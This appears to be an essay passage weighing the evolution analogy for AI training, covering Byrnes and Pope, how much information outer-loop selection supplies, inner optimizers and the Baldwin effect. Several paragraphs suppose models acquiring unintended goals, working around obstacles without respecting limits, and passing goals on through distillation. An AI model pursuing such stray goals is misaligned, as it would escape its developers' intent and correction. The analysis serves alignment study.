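Two critics of the evolution analogy think natural selection corresponds to something outside the training run. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Steven Byrnes compares the genome to the code that trains a model.

| In biology | In the older analogy | In Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent | Engineers writing the training code |
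| Learning during a lifetime | The trained model at work | Gradient descent |
| An adult's knowledge and habits | What the model works out in use | The trained model |

On this view, an automated outer loop could take over part of the engineers' role, but Byrnes doubts it could do the main design work. A run that builds an understanding of the world from scratch would probably take weeks or months, so a search over such runs would yield only "dozens of bits", enough to tune a few settings. He also expects programmers to study each result and form hypotheses instead of waiting for a blind search to finish.

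A commenter replied that automated searches had already discovered learning algorithms, including temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the difference between successive predictions. Byrnes answered that the search had chosen a formula of at most 104 bits, that the rest of the system would probably take thousands of lines of human-written code, and that the researchers had deliberately made the search space wide enough to include known methods. Another commenter pointed out that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could learn from examples in its prompt although nobody had designed that ability. This is a better counterexample to the claim that people design all learning algorithms, but the ability came from gradient descent, so it doesn't show that an outer loop can discover them.

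Pope makes a similar comparison about values. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process and reward circuitry but could not edit what anyone learned. Each person then acquired values from experience. Pope therefore regards ancestral and modern humans as two training runs on different data, not as one trained model that behaves differently after release. In AI, he expects values to come mostly from the training data. He expects replacing one version of gradient descent with another to have little effect on how nice a model is, and he calls choices of architecture "values neutral" in a way that choices of data are not.

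If Pope is right, an outer loop over architectures and learning rates changes how well models learn but has little effect on their goals. But developers also compare data mixtures and reward designs, which he expects to affect those goals. A company that keeps whichever reward design produces the most completed tasks is therefore selecting among influences on a model's goals. Pope considers it riskier for AIs to refine their own training data repeatedly than to do ordinary research on AI capabilities, because the feedback could move them away from human values. His argument therefore limits the repair to the part of the outer loop that selects data and rewards.

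### Answers to Byrnes and Pope

According to Pope, a developer would have to do three things to repeat the human case: deliberately create an inner optimizer, give it about a billion times the optimization power of the outer one, and let it run unsupervised. One published response objects that these conditions are too strict, because a goal-seeking process could arise inside a model without anyone intending it and would need only to be better than the outer process at the relevant tasks. The response also argues that the human case must count as some evidence, because people would worry less about AI if humans had turned out to care mainly about having descendants.

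Pope answers that an observation supports a theory only if the theory makes it more probable. He thinks the peculiarities of evolution made the human outcome almost certain, whether or not selection tends to produce stray goals in general. He also rejects the version of the argument in which programmers play the role of evolution, because different causes drive their choices.

This reasoning is valid, but it requires great confidence in his explanation. Suppose someone gives the explanation a 50 percent chance of being right, and thinks that if it is wrong, stray human goals would have been very unlikely without a general tendency. The human case is then about twice as likely if the tendency exists as if it doesn't, so it should roughly double that person's odds that it does.

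*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls part of Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. In that account, animals other than humans pass information to their young only through genes, and human abilities took off when culture let people keep what earlier generations had learned. Yet young songbirds learn songs from adults. A defender can answer that such traditions don't accumulate, so each generation gets about the same benefit from them as the one before. This dispute is about how suddenly abilities grow, and resolving it would not show where goals come from.

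A newer objection concerns reasoning models. A model that works on one problem for a very long time does much of its searching between weight updates, much like an animal learning over a lifetime between two steps of evolution. One reply is that training can respond to what the model wrote along the way, as it did in Google's accident, whereas genes can't record what an animal saw. The model also begins each problem with whatever it has already learned about human values.

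Byrnes later proposed a compromise, which *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* summarizes. He replaces evolution with an imagined designer, Ev, who sets up the first humans and then leaves for 100,000 years. She gives them a taste for sweetness that suits the food around them but doesn't foresee ice cream. Ev corresponds to AI programmers, who choose what to reward but may not foresee how a model will pursue it. Programmers can inspect the results after every run, so the comparison fits best when a model acts for a long time without anyone checking it.

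Neither critic claims that an AI will get the right goals without deliberate effort. Byrnes expects that giving an AI the right goals will be very difficult even if people design its learning algorithm.

### How much information each process supplies

Byrnes's main objection is about quantity. The table sets the bit limit on choosing among runs beside rough ceilings for other processes.

| Source | Ceiling, in bits |
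|---|---|
| Choosing one of 1,000 training runs | 10 |
| Doing this in ten successive generations | 100 |
| Marking a million answers right or wrong in reinforcement learning | 1 million |
| A million generations in which genes decide which half of the young breed | 1 million |
| Everything a human genome can store, at 750 megabytes | 6 billion |
| Everything 32 billion weights can store, at 16 bits each | 512 billion |

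The row for a million generations is only an illustration, since sexual reproduction mixes genes and can let selection act on many at once. The last two rows are storage limits, and neither a genome nor a model uses all its space for useful information. Even so, the gap is very large. If each of the 5.5 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's main pretraining run taught the model a hundredth of a bit, the total would be 55 billion bits.

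Evolved adaptations took very many generations. Ten generations of AI models cannot make up for this with more candidates, because going from 1,000 to a million candidates only doubles the bits of information from each choice. An outer loop is therefore very unlikely to build a planner from scratch, as with other complex traits. Reinforcement learning can supply far more information about results within a single run, so if selecting on results creates goals, reinforcement learning is the first place to look for them.

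Hubinger and colleagues also mention that natural selection, unlike gradient descent, acts through a narrow channel, because it shapes a brain only through DNA. This favors compact procedures, such as search, over long lists of responses. An outer loop over recipes has a narrow channel too, but the pressure to be compact falls on the recipe, and the trained model can still learn detail from the training data.

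A few bits can still matter a great deal when they decide between models that earn the same reward in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that seeks doors and one that seeks red things would earn the same reward. If half of all runs produce each kind of agent, a developer can choose between them with one bit, by testing them in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors.

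In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that values button presses behaves exactly like one that values light. A developer would have to disconnect the button or look inside the agents to tell them apart.

The same reasoning applies to how strongly a model pursues goals. Suppose a fifth of post-training runs produce a model that keeps working around obstacles, and such models always beat the others on a benchmark of long tasks. The best of ten runs will then be persistent 89 percent of the time. Raising the share from 20 to 89 percent takes only 1.6 bits of selection, and every model trained from the winner's weights starts with the trait. The outer loop can therefore make goal-directed AI much more common if training already produces some. A developer who also tests whether models respect limits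 can use the same few bits to favor models that stop when they should.

### The Baldwin effect

A developer who keeps only the recipe throws away whatever goals the trial models learned. Selection can still favor recipes that make those goals easy to learn, a process biologists call the Baldwin effect. Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) demonstrated it with the simulation that Frank later simplified.

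Each simulated organism has a brain with 20 possible connections, and the brain is useful only if all 20 are made. A separate gene controls each connection and comes in three forms: a 1 makes the connection, a 0 omits it, and a question mark leaves it to learning. The organism learns by setting all its undecided connections at random on every trial, and it stops if it hits the right arrangement.

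Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation as well as learning*, gives the numbers. There were 1,000 organisms with 1,000 trials each, and at the start half of the genes were question marks, a quarter were 1s and a quarter were 0s. An organism with even one 0 could never succeed. The others had more offspring the sooner they succeeded, according to a formula that Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, write for organisms that learn the answer on trial g:

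fitness = 1 + 19 × (1 − g ÷ 1,000)

An organism that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, one that succeeds on trial 500 has 10.5, and one born with all 20 connections right has 20.

Without learning, a first generation of 1,000 organisms with random 1s and 0s has only about a 0.1 percent chance of including the one right arrangement out of about a million. With learning, the chance that at least one organism in the first generation finds it is roughly 40 percent. For example, an organism with ten 1s and ten question marks has to guess one setting out of 1,024, and has a 62 percent chance of doing so in 1,000 trials. Offspring inherit none of the guesses, so selection favors genes that make the answer easier to find.

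After about 20 generations the 0s had disappeared, leaving about 55 percent 1s and 45 percent question marks. Hinton and Nowlan never saw evolution solve the problem without learning. They also noticed little selection pressure to replace the last few question marks, because an organism with four of them needs only 16 trials on average, which gives it a fitness of 19.7, almost as high as if it had the answer from birth.

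Fontanari and Santos object that this result shows only that selection favors the ability to learn. In the full Baldwin effect, the learned behavior becomes innate, so the question marks would also have to disappear. Fontanari and Santos ran the simulation until every organism had the same genes. The all-correct genotype took over in 16.7 percent of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimate that without learning this would happen in about one run in 10 million. But learning lowers the chance that the correct genotype takes over if question marks are rare at the start, and if learning is too easy, there is little selection pressure for the behavior to become innate.

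An outer loop that keeps only recipes could also make planning more likely. If trial models that learn to plan score better, developers will keep the data, rewards and settings that make planning easy to learn, even if they delete every trial model. Each new model must learn its goals again, and these may vary with the random seed. Once training reliably produces models that plan, there is little further pressure to build planning into the recipe.

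With distillation, a student model doesn't have to learn everything again. In the simulation, this would be like an organism telling its offspring how to set the switches, so that one with ten question marks could skip the search through 1,024 settings. Hinton and Nowlan explain that genes can't easily pass on a learned trait this way, because the organism would have to work backward through development and learning to find which genes would have produced it, which is extremely hard to compute. A student model avoids that calculation by learning from the teacher's outputs.

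Pope compares human culture to distillation. He estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, so even if culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, it keeps the equivalent of 120,000 updates. A rare AI goal must arise anew in each model under the Baldwin effect, but it may need to arise only once under distillation, because student models could pick it up, as Tang and Yen's students picked up an attitude to harm.
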